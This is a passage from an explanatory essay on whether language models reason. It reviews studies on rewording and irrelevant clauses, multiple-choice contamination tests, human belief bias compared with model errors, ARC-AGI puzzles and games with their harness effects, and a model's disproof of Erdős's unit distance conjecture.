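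None of this explains the models' errors on the kiwi problem. Długosz and colleagues did not retest problems with irrelevant clauses, and GPT-4o's 32-point drop on those is far too large to be noise. The mistakes also follow a consistent pattern, as we would expect if the models were relying on surface cues. Models subtracted the smaller kiwis, and they tended to multiply when a problem mentioned a "discount", whatever the context.

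### None of the other answers

Multiple-choice tests offer a cleaner way to look for contamination. If a question asks for the capital of Australia and offers Sydney, Melbourne, Canberra and Perth, researchers can replace "Canberra" with "None of the other answers", which becomes the right option. A model then has to reject the other three cities, because it can no longer succeed by recognising a familiar pairing of question and answer.

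Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, made this change for 16 models. They used MMLU, a public benchmark that covers 57 subjects, and a set of Spanish university-entrance questions that nobody had published. An earlier version of the study, *None of the Others* (2025), gives the scores. These are for the English questions:

| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, changed | Private exam, original | Private exam, changed |
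|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 92% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 60% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 85% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 87% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 72% | 14% |

On average, the models lost 57% of their accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the private exam. If contamination were the main cause, accuracy should have fallen much less on the private exam. The seven-point gap suggests that contamination plays only a small part.

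GPT-3.5's 9% is well below the 25% that guessing among four options would give, so the model was avoiding the right answer. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models have learned from real exams that "none of the others" is usually wrong, which is a surface cue about how people write tests. The change also makes the questions harder by requiring more knowledge of the wrong options. A student who recognises "Canberra" at once may be less sure that Melbourne was never the capital (it was the seat of government until 1927). Some of the drop in scores therefore has little to do with reasoning.

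Scores fell least for the models trained to reason, and a model's size did not predict its performance well. All 16 models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but the pattern is consistent with o1-preview's better results on GSM-Symbolic.

### Common tasks and rare ones

Models can also do better on a task simply because it is common. In the shift ciphers on which researchers tested Claude 3.0, moving letters 12 places takes the same method as moving them 13, but people on the internet use 13 far more often.

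In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview on such tasks within weeks of its release. They had shown that earlier models do better when the right answer is likely text, and wanted to know whether reinforcement learning had fixed this. It had helped a great deal. On the standard versions of the tasks, o1-preview did about as well on rare variants as on common ones, while the older models did much worse on at least some of the rare variants.

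Yet the old pattern reappeared when the tasks got harder. o1-preview decoded 92% of messages when the hidden text was a very likely sentence and 47% when it was very unlikely. It handled shifts of 12 and 13 equally well on the most likely messages, but did worse with 12 than with 13 on the others. When every word in a list began with the letter "i", it sorted the list more accurately into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

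o1-preview was almost equally accurate at forming acronyms from the first letters of words (100%) and from the second letters (99.9%), but it used far more tokens for the second letters. This is a mild kind of sensitivity. A person would also have to concentrate harder on second letters, and nobody would conclude from this that the person didn't understand the task.

These results can be explained without contamination, because a sentence can be likely even if it never appeared in the training data. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict text will lean towards likely text while writing its steps, and perhaps again when choosing between possible answers.

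### The "mirage" study

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) at Arizona State University made the strongest claim about wording and novelty. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, they argue that a chain of thought works only on problems that resemble the training data. Nobody outside a company knows exactly what data its commercial models were trained on, so the researchers trained small models from scratch on strings of letters.

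The models learned two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each training example showed two operations applied in a row, with the intermediate string written out. The models got 100% of the test strings right on combinations they had seen in training. The researchers then trained on three of the four combinations and tested on the fourth, which moves the first letter to the end twice. The models got 0.01% right.

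On that held-back combination, the models always wrote the correct intermediate string but almost always gave a wrong answer. When the researchers trained a model on one order of the two operations and tested it on the opposite order, it wrote the steps in the order it had been trained on, which was wrong, but got every answer right. The order of the operations doesn't affect the result, so APPLE becomes CCYRN either way.

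Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and tried to add or drop letters to get back to four.

The experiment shows convincingly that a network can produce neat steps without having learned operations it can recombine. It is weaker evidence about large models, because a network trained only on letter strings can't have learned elsewhere that "do it twice" is a general idea. Adding new combinations amounting to only about 15 examples in 100,000 was also enough for the models to generalise, much as a few examples were enough to get Qu's digit-string models started. The researchers found similar trends when they fine-tuned two larger open models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on the letter tasks.

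Their theorem doesn't add much. In simplified form, it states that

error on new problems ≤ error in training + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more data,

where B is the largest possible error and Δ measures how far the new problems differ from the training problems, from 0 (the same mixture) to 1 (no overlap). An error can't exceed B, so once Δ reaches one half the inequality holds for any system whatever. It permits failure on unfamiliar problems but doesn't predict it. A pocket calculator satisfies it too.

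To illustrate the mirage in a commercial model, Zhao and colleagues asked a version of Google's Gemini whether the United States was founded in a leap year or a normal one. Its answer explained that 1776 is a leap year because it is divisible by 4 and isn't a century year, but then concluded that the country was founded in a normal year. The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* reports that GPT-5 Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro both solved the problem easily. That was one reporter's informal check, but a single contradiction from one model is weak evidence about the whole method.

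### How newer models score

In March 2026, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, reran the kiwi experiment on GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which was then among the best models available. Apple had not released its questions with irrelevant clauses, so the rerun used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 945 new ones. On the full set, scores fell about as far as they had in 2024.

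But many of the new clauses were arguably relevant. In one, a referee later confirmed three of a basketball player's baskets as two-pointers, which could well change the total. GPT-5.5 checked every question and classified only 117 of the clauses as irrelevant, such as one stating that four of the boys in a group are siblings of some of the girls. On the questions with those 117 clauses, the models' scores fell by 0 to 2 percentage points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero.

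GPT-4o was among the models whose performance barely dropped, so progress since 2024 can't be the whole explanation. According to the post, models sensibly assume that if a question mentions something, the person asking probably meant it to count.

This defence works for the basketball player but less well for Apple's published examples, since a small kiwi is still a kiwi and Liam asked what to pay now. The language model that did the filtering may also label a clause ambiguous because it is the kind that confuses language models. A second check, by Claude Opus, kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12% and still found no measurable drop, which gives the defence some support. But the two models often disagreed about borderline cases, and 117 questions are too few to rule out a drop of a few points.

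Opus 4.6 is no longer a leading model. The nearest thing to a rewording test for its successors is Google DeepMind's exam of easy questions, which are grouped into close variants. The best model answered every variant correctly in 92.4% of the groups, and most errors involved images. The evidence suggests that rewording is now a minor problem for the best models on short word problems in plain text.

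### People's logic bends to content too

The argument "All dogs breathe air, and all poodles breathe air, so all poodles are dogs" has the same form as "All dogs breathe air, and all cats breathe air, so all cats are dogs." The conclusion doesn't follow in either case, but people are much more willing to accept the first argument because they already believe its conclusion. Psychologists call this belief bias and have documented it since at least the early 1980s.

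A card task that the psychologist Peter Wason described in 1968 illustrates the same point about rules. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards you must turn over to check the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The answer is E and 7, since only a vowel with an odd number could break the rule. Many people choose E and 4, but most people get a logically identical version right. When the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, and the cards show beer, cola, 25 and 16, they turn over beer and 16.

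Surface details can affect people's judgments even in arithmetic. The psychologist Gary Lupyan found that people who can state the rule for even numbers are slow to recognise 798 as even and often mistake it for odd. Many who get it right still say that 798 is "less even" than 400.

These people would fail the procedure test by the standard that Mirzadeh and colleagues apply to models. They can state the rule, but a change that should be irrelevant stops them from applying it. So either most adults don't reason, or a system that fails the test in this way may still be able to reason.

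### The soup on the table

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models the same short scenarios about everyday life, each with two possible endings. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. The correct answer is colder, because the soup isn't on the stove.

People got 71% of the questions right, where guessing would give 50%, and their success depended heavily on details that shouldn't matter. When there was coffee on the table, 79% answered correctly, but fewer than 1% did when there was stew. People also did better when a city was north of Ali than when a painting was. Both stay north if Ali turns around, but a painting suggests a room, where few people think in compass directions.

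The models made mistakes in similar places to people. Gemma 4 12B, the open model that resembled people most closely, got 61% right. Its results had a correlation of 0.89 with people's across kinds of scenario and question format, but only 0.40 when just an object changed, such as from coffee to stew.

Carelessness doesn't explain the human errors. A second group of 70 people tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same questions again, and some gave reasons for their wrong answers. The researchers also looked for signs that participants had secretly used a chatbot and found none.

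The researchers then looked inside the open models for the source of the resemblance, concentrating on attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They ran a model on "The painting is North of Ali" and replaced the activity of one head with that head's activity on a slightly different sentence. Changing "North" to "South" should affect the answer, but changing "painting" to "mountain" should not. They classed a head as abstract if it mattered more for the first kind of change, and as content-sensitive if it mattered more for the second.

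The models contained both kinds. When the researchers switched off the most content-sensitive heads in Gemma 4 12B, it matched people much less closely. Switching off the most abstract heads did less damage than switching off random heads. The results held across the 15 models they examined this way. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that models answer like people because they match patterns, and that people's everyday reasoning probably relies on pattern matching too.

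The method partly guarantees the conclusion about models. People's answers vary with content, and content-sensitive heads are by definition the ones that make a model's answers do the same, so removing them is bound to weaken the match. The small effect of the abstract heads was less predictable. Extending the conclusion to people is more speculative, because the experiment switched off components only in models.

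The human errors also have a charitable reading. Someone who reads that stew is on the table and that Ali turns on the stove may assume the stove is mentioned because Ali is about to heat the stew. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* offers the same defence for models that subtract small fruit. Anyone who accepts it for people ought to consider it for models, and vice versa.

The best models resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% of the scenarios right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, largely by avoiding mistakes that people made. Outsiders can't inspect GPT-5.2's internals, so the study can't show whether GPT-5.2 has a more abstract model of the world or simply better patterns.

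### Solving time and token counts

People and models can be compared by effort as well as by errors. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, de Varda and colleagues compared the length of a reasoning model's chains of thought with the time people took on the same problems. According to MIT News, people have to take their time with the same problems that need the most processing from reasoning models.

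*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) compares the number of tokens DeepSeek-R1 used with the time people took on the same problems. The correlation averaged 0.57 among problems of the same type and was 0.97 between the averages for each type. The 0.97 is less impressive than it looks because it rests on only seven tasks. Within a type, token counts account for about a third of the variation in people's times (0.57² ≈ 0.32), which is substantial but leaves most of it unexplained.

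Question length alone could produce such a match, because longer questions take people longer to read and may also prompt longer chains. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) statistically removed the effect of question length and still found a clear relationship for the open model GPT-OSS-120B.

Vankov and colleagues also pointed out that models write long chains even for 2 + 2. Dujmović compared the argument to concluding that a car has wings because it, like a bird, takes longer over a longer journey. De Varda and colleagues replied that their claim is about how demanding problems are, not the steps people or models take to solve them.

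Hu and Wang tried to test the relationship by setting two GPT-OSS models to low, medium or high effort. The match with people hardly changed, but on arithmetic the length of the chains hardly changed either, so the setting was a poor test for arithmetic. Their comparison of easy and hard sums is more informative. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models used more tokens for three numbers than for two, for two-digit numbers than for one-digit ones, and for sums with a carry than for sums without. Carrying reliably slowed people down when the sum was in digits but not when it was in words, and GPT-OSS-120B showed the same difference, which it wouldn't if it were merely padding its answers.

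The resemblance also seems to depend on training. Hu and colleagues found in an earlier study that models which only imitate a reasoning model's written solutions keep the long chains but lose much of the match with people, with the correlation falling from 0.64 to 0.34. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) tested reasoning models on made-up words and found no general correspondence between the number of tokens they used and people's response times, although o4-mini used more tokens on the items that slowed people down.

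### What "human-like" can fairly mean

Everyday scenarios that are hard for people are also hard for many models, and reasoning models tend to write more where people take longer. This evidence supports a more modest use of "human-like" than in the headlines that praised o1's reasoning. Similar behaviour doesn't show that a model and a person reach an answer in the same way, and in Studdiford and Lupyan's study the most accurate models were among the less human-like.

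Some model errors do differ in kind from human ones. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, separate mistakes in which models copy human biases from mistakes that people normally avoid. Belief bias and the soup example belong to the first group. The second includes the misaligned digits in long sums. It also includes errors in recalling a later update, since earlier information interferes with recall much more in models than in people.

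The shift cipher shows the difference most clearly. A person with a pencil can move each letter back 12 places as easily as 13, and perhaps slightly faster. o1-preview did worse with 12 on all but the most probable messages. Its performance matched how often people use each shift on the internet, which doesn't affect how much work the decoding takes.

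## Working out unfamiliar rules

o1-preview decoded a common cipher more accurately than a rare one that takes the same method, so familiarity still helped it. The novelty test asks how well a model does when the rule itself is unfamiliar. The best-known tests of this kind are the ARC-AGI puzzles, which the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus.

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, or how little experience a system needs to become good at something new. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill at a game such as Go with enough practice data. A fair comparison also has to control for what each system knows at the start. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that the puzzles therefore assume only "core knowledge", such as simple counting and the idea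 that a grid contains separate objects. Children typically have this knowledge by age four.

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell right. Suppose the first pair starts with, from top to bottom, a red bar of 2 cells, a blue block of 6, a green block of 8 and a yellow bar of 3. Only the blue and green blocks remain in the second grid. The second pair starts with shapes of 1, 9 and 4 cells, in the same order, and only the 9-cell shape remains. The new grid has shapes of 12, 2, 5 and 7 cells from top to bottom. Most people would remove the top and bottom shapes, leaving those of 2 and 5 cells. But removing the two smallest shapes also fits both pairs, and would leave those of 12 and 7 cells.

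### o1, o3 and the first two versions

The results on the first two versions are now mostly of historical interest. The winner of the first ARC contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying out combinations of hand-written operations. Language models that answered without reasoning did poorly. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, credits o1 and o3 with the first signs of "fluid intelligence" in language models, meaning the ability to handle problems they have not learned a method for. In December 2024, a preview of o3 scored 76% at low reasoning effort and 88% at high effort. According to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, 1,729 people recruited online averaged 64% on a different and somewhat easier set of puzzles.

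ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. ARC Prize (2025) reported that by December 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had reached 37.6%, and a system that made Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly revise its solutions had reached 54%. GPT-6.2 now scores 95.8%.

The official puzzles are hidden, but a developer can have a model generate millions of similar ones, keep the solutions that a program confirms, and train on them. Chollet and colleagues found a sign that ARC puzzles were well represented in Gemini 3's training data. They gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colours, and its reasoning included "Target is Green (3)". ARC assigns green to 3. They couldn't tell whether Google had trained on such puzzles deliberately, or how much the training had helped.

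### Right grids, wrong rules

A correct grid doesn't show which rule the solver found, so *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) also asked models for the rule. The team, mostly from the Santa Fe Institute and including Melanie Mitchell, used ConceptARC, which has 480 simple puzzles about 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". For each puzzle, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had to return the output grid and a rule in plain English, as people had done in an earlier study. One researcher classified each rule as intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, or wrong, and another checked the classification.

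When o3 received the grids as numbers and could run code, it got 75.6% of them right, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of its right answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, as did about the same share of Gemini's, 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's.

One puzzle required removing the top and bottom shapes, as in the example above. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. This fitted the examples but gave the wrong final grid. In another, the answer was the middle colour in a row. Claude's rule was to find the rarest colours, sort their numbers and take the second smallest. This correctly gives 3 for a row numbered 6, 3, 1, but it also gives 3 for 6, 1, 3, where the middle colour is 1.

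The gap between 27% for the models and 7% for people is less certain than it appears. People saw pictures, while the models received numbers, with no indication that these were arbitrary. People who received only numbers might also find patterns in them. The researchers also couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with right answers. If all of those were shortcuts, the human figure would rise to about 26%. That is an extreme assumption, but even a moderate number of shortcuts among them would narrow the gap. A model's stated rule may also differ from whatever produced its grid, though the two matched in more than 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues examined.

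Accuracy can also understate how often a model finds the intended rule. Given the puzzles as images, o3 produced the right grid 29.2% of the time but stated the intended rule 40.0% of the time. It often had trouble with details such as grid size.

A follow-up, *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, November 2026), tested open models on 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids to make lucky answers less likely. The most accurate model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If a model with 63% accuracy were equally likely to succeed on every grid, it would get all ten right only about 1% of the time. The models had therefore probably found dependable rules for some puzzles and unreliable ones for many others. Their internal representations of puzzles with similar operations, such as moving or recolouring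 an object, were also similar, even when the rules differed. This suggests that the models form some general ideas, though these matched operations better than concepts such as "inside and outside".

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with 135 small games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The official prompt includes "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", but doesn't explain the rules or what counts as winning. In the game cd82, for example, one key turns a container and another dips it in paint, and the player has to recreate a picture shown in the top left corner. The player must discover all of this by trying things out.

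Each game has several levels. The first is easy and works as a tutorial, while later levels require the player to combine what they have learned. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried not to copy existing games. They also rejected levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 tries. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. Another 55 are semi-private, which means ARC Prize uses them to test commercial models but doesn't publish them. The last 55 are reserved for its contest. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics.

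The score measures how many actions a player needs compared with people:

level score = (human actions / model actions)²

A model that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 gets 1% for that level. A model that needs fewer actions than a person can get at most 115%. Thinking doesn't count as an action, however long it takes. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A model that matches people on levels 1 and 2, takes twice as many actions on level 3 and never finishes level 4 scores (1 × 100% + 2 × 100% + 3 × 25%) / 15 = 25%.

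ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the human figures come from 458 members of the public who played at a test centre in San Francisco. They had one attempt at each game and received about $130 for the session, plus $5 for each game they solved. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A score of 100% therefore means completing every level about as efficiently as a typical successful player.

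That is a much higher standard than the average participant met. ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by people because at least two people, usually out of about ten, solved each one. But in the data for the 25 public games, players finished only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on those games. *momom2's Shortform*, a post on a discussion site, calls the contrast between "100%" for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose their measure to get a striking result. The criticism of the baseline is fair, and squaring the ratio does push inefficient players towards zero, but the gap between 48% and under 1% is still very large. The high baseline also makes the later scores near 100% more impressive.

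### From under 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.5%. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 attempts by these two models and found that they often noticed what a key did but didn't work out what it was for. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its sixth move that one key turned the container and another dipped it, but it never used them to copy the picture. The models also mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris and Frogger. In another game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions with a wrong theory of what clicking did, then kept to that theory and got stuck on the next level.

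The format probably caused part of the difficulty. *DiG-bench* (2026) imitated five of the public games using short strings of text instead of grids, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level, though its official score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.4%. The imitations weren't exact, since some of the original puzzles depend on spatial relationships, but the model could clearly work out rules when the games were in text.

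Scores then rose within six months. The table shows results on the semi-private games with each of the two harnesses ARC Prize now uses.

| Model | Released | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
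| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | – | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The newest figures for the standard harness come from *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), and those for the other harness from ARC Prize's *Results*.

Many smaller and open models still score below 10% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 5.8%, Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 2.8% and the open version of Meta's Muse Spark scores 0.4%. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, gets 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Evidently, a model that is good at finding rules from prepared examples may still be unable to find them by experiment. Systems built specially for the games can do much better without a commercial model. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a score of 72.56% for the winner of this year's contest, whose winning entries are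 open source and can run offline.

### What the harness gap shows

The standard harness keeps the visible text of a model's replies, including any notes it wrote, but discards its private reasoning after every move. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), this meant GPT-5.6 Sol had to interpret the game afresh on each turn. Its oldest moves also disappeared once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the oldest text with a summary, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens.

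ARC Prize then added a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which allows these settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores at six levels of reasoning effort. With the Provider Adapter, they all fall between 96.7% and 99.9%. With the standard harness, they range from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at the maximum. Astra did better with private reasoning switched off (35.2%) than at low effort, probably because it then wrote more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the standard harness keeps.

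The gap shows that Astra could work out nearly all the games but often failed to write down what it would need later. It doesn't show that the harness solved the games, because the Provider Adapter contains no information about them and GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% on the easier public set with similar settings. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet responded to OpenAI's results by saying that general settings available to every customer are fair but harnesses built for the benchmark are not. One such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game but left it at 0% on another.

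The gap also affects comparisons over time. News reports contrasted Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but those scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the like-for-like figures as 62.7% and 7.8%, still a large improvement. Rankings also depend on the harness. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness but loses by 2 with the other.

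Which harness is fairer depends on what the test is meant to measure. People remember their own thoughts from one move to the next, so the Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions in which people played. But choosing what to write down is also a useful skill, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. It says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

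With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and an average of 52% fewer per level. By the benchmark's measure, it learned the games more efficiently than people did, but that measure doesn't count thinking or any earlier training. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game before bonuses.

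### How Astra represents a game

In its notes, Astra invented a compact notation for each unfamiliar game, which it used to list the objects, their positions, the rules it had found and the moves it planned. In a game with adjustable mechanisms, one plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of two mechanisms and the other numbers are target lengths. In another game, it recorded the player's state as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west", where "empty" means the player was carrying nothing. Claude Opus 5 had done something similar in July, when it wrote equations for reflections.

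Such notes are better evidence than many chains of thought that a model's written reasoning affects what it does. In the standard harness, Astra's private reasoning disappears after each move, so a fact it found a hundred moves ago can affect its play only through its visible replies or what is still on the screen. The clearest test would be to change a coordinate in the notes and see whether Astra goes to the wrong place.

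ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness that let it write and run programs. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and predict the patrols. Another program compared the predictions with what happened on the screen. This is a way of testing hypotheses, though the result reflects the combined abilities of the model and its tools. Human players could not run code and had no scratch pad.

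### Practice on similar games

The models that did well all came out months after ARC-AGI-3 became public, so their developers could have trained them on similar games. The strongest sign of this comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, which describes Guanghan Ning's tests of Claude Opus 5 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games that Ning keeps. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 much less in these games than in ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

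Ning said this pattern fits training on games of the same type. Greg Kamradt, one of the creators of ARC-AGI-3, replied that the low score on one unusual game could be a fluke, and that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite being far behind overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, though by less. Nobody outside Anthropic knows what Opus 5 was trained on.

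Exposure to the public games can't explain the jump. GPT-5.5 came out after those games did, and *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) warns that it may have seen them in training, yet it scored only 0.43%. The official scores also come from hidden games with largely different mechanics. Deliberate training on thousands of similar games is a more plausible explanation. It could teach a model to try every key, record what changes and drop a theory that fails, and those habits would help in any game with this format. The model would still have to discover the rules of each new game, but the kind of task would be familiar, and Chollet's definition is meant to measure how well a model handles unfamiliar kinds of task.

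New games can help check whether a model has memorised the public ones. For *Continual-ARC* (2026), AI agents wrote new games in the ARC-AGI-3 format, and the researchers kept 25. An open model, GLM-5.3 Flash, solved 43% of the levels in these games and 40% in the public ones, so it showed no sign of having memorised the public games. But the researchers had chosen the new games so that another model, Kimi, did as well on them as on the public ones. If both models had trained on the public games, this would have led the researchers to choose easier new games, hiding the advantage from that training. Because the new games use the same format as the public ones, they also can't show whether a model has trained on that format in general.

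A better experiment would control what the models are trained on. *Witness* (2026) does this by training language models on games with hidden rules, then testing them separately on new combinations of those rules and on rules absent from training. The leading companies could run the same comparison on their own models, since they know which games they trained them on.

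## Proving theorems nobody had proved

Open problems in mathematics are a good novelty test because a model's training data can't contain a proof that nobody has found, whereas a company can train a model on thousands of games like those in ARC-AGI-3. Open problems are also a demanding result test, since a proof is either right or wrong and experts or a computer can check it.

### From contests to research

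o1 became known for its scores on the AIME, which asks only for whole numbers. The International Mathematical Olympiad requires complete written proofs, and in July 2025 reasoning models reached its gold-medal standard. Gary Marcus, the critic who had complained about MathGLM's multiplication, wrote with Ernest Davis that even very successful scientists may keep such a medal on their CVs all their lives, as Quanta Magazine recalls.

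Early results on research problems were more modest than those on olympiad problems, which have known solutions. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried an AI system called AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in 2025. AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23 and matched it on 36.

Progress was much faster in 2026. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. GPT-5.5 later reached about 75%, and Claude Fable 5 reached 88%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 97.6% for that model.

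### The unit distance problem

The first famous open problem that a model solved by itself was a question Paul Erdős posed in 1946: if you place n points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because most points have four neighbours and each pair contains two points.

Erdős found that a shrunken grid does better, because the unit can then be a distance that separates grid points in many directions. For example, 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point in a large grid has 16 others at a distance of √65, such as those one step across and eight up, or seven across and four down. If √65 is the unit, about 8n pairs are one unit apart. The number 65 is 5 × 13, and multiplying it by 17 doubles the number of directions, as does each further prime that leaves a remainder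 of 1 when divided by 4.

But each extra prime also makes the distance longer, so the grid has to be bigger. The number of pairs grows like

n^(1 + C/log log n),

where C is a constant. The second part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, which means that for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs eventually stays below n^(1+δ).

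On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. For some fixed δ > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs one unit apart. The mathematician Will Sawin soon showed in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) that δ can be 0.014. This is a small gain, since n^1.014 doesn't exceed 8n until n has 65 digits, but the conjecture is about what happens as n grows without limit.

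### Fixed primes in ever larger number systems

A grid point *a* steps across and *b* steps up can stand for the number *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. These numbers, called Gaussian integers, have their own primes. Erdős in effect kept this number system and used more and more primes. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, explain that the model instead kept a fixed set of primes and moved to ever larger number systems.

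The whole numbers of such a system form a regular lattice in many dimensions. As the number of dimensions grows, a prime such as 101 can split into more and more factors. Each factor adds another choice in building a number of length 1, so the count of such numbers grows exponentially. The proof takes the lattice points inside a bounded region and flattens them onto a plane. Flattening usually changes distances, but in the number systems the proof uses, a number that has length 1 in one of the planes that make up the larger space has length 1 in all of them. Points that differ by such a number therefore stay exactly one unit apart.

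The numbers of points and pairs now both grow exponentially. Suppose a system of size f gave 10^f points and 11^f pairs. With f = 100, there would be 10^100 points and about 10^104 pairs, giving an exponent of about 1.04. The exponent would be the same for any other f, whereas the advantage of Erdős's grids fades as they grow. In the mathematicians' simplified proof, the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10^−38, but any fixed amount above 1 disproves the conjecture.

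This works only if the lattice doesn't become too sparse as the number of dimensions increases. In the 1960s, Golod and Shafarevich developed the theory that guarantees suitable number systems exist.

Sawin explains why people were likely to miss the idea. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick a different number system, keep it fixed and use more primes. Every choice of system gives Erdős's result again, so nothing suggests that larger systems would help. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the paper's nine contributors, had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of letting the systems grow, but found the prospect "very scary". Most mathematicians also believed Erdős was right and had little reason to look for a counterexample.

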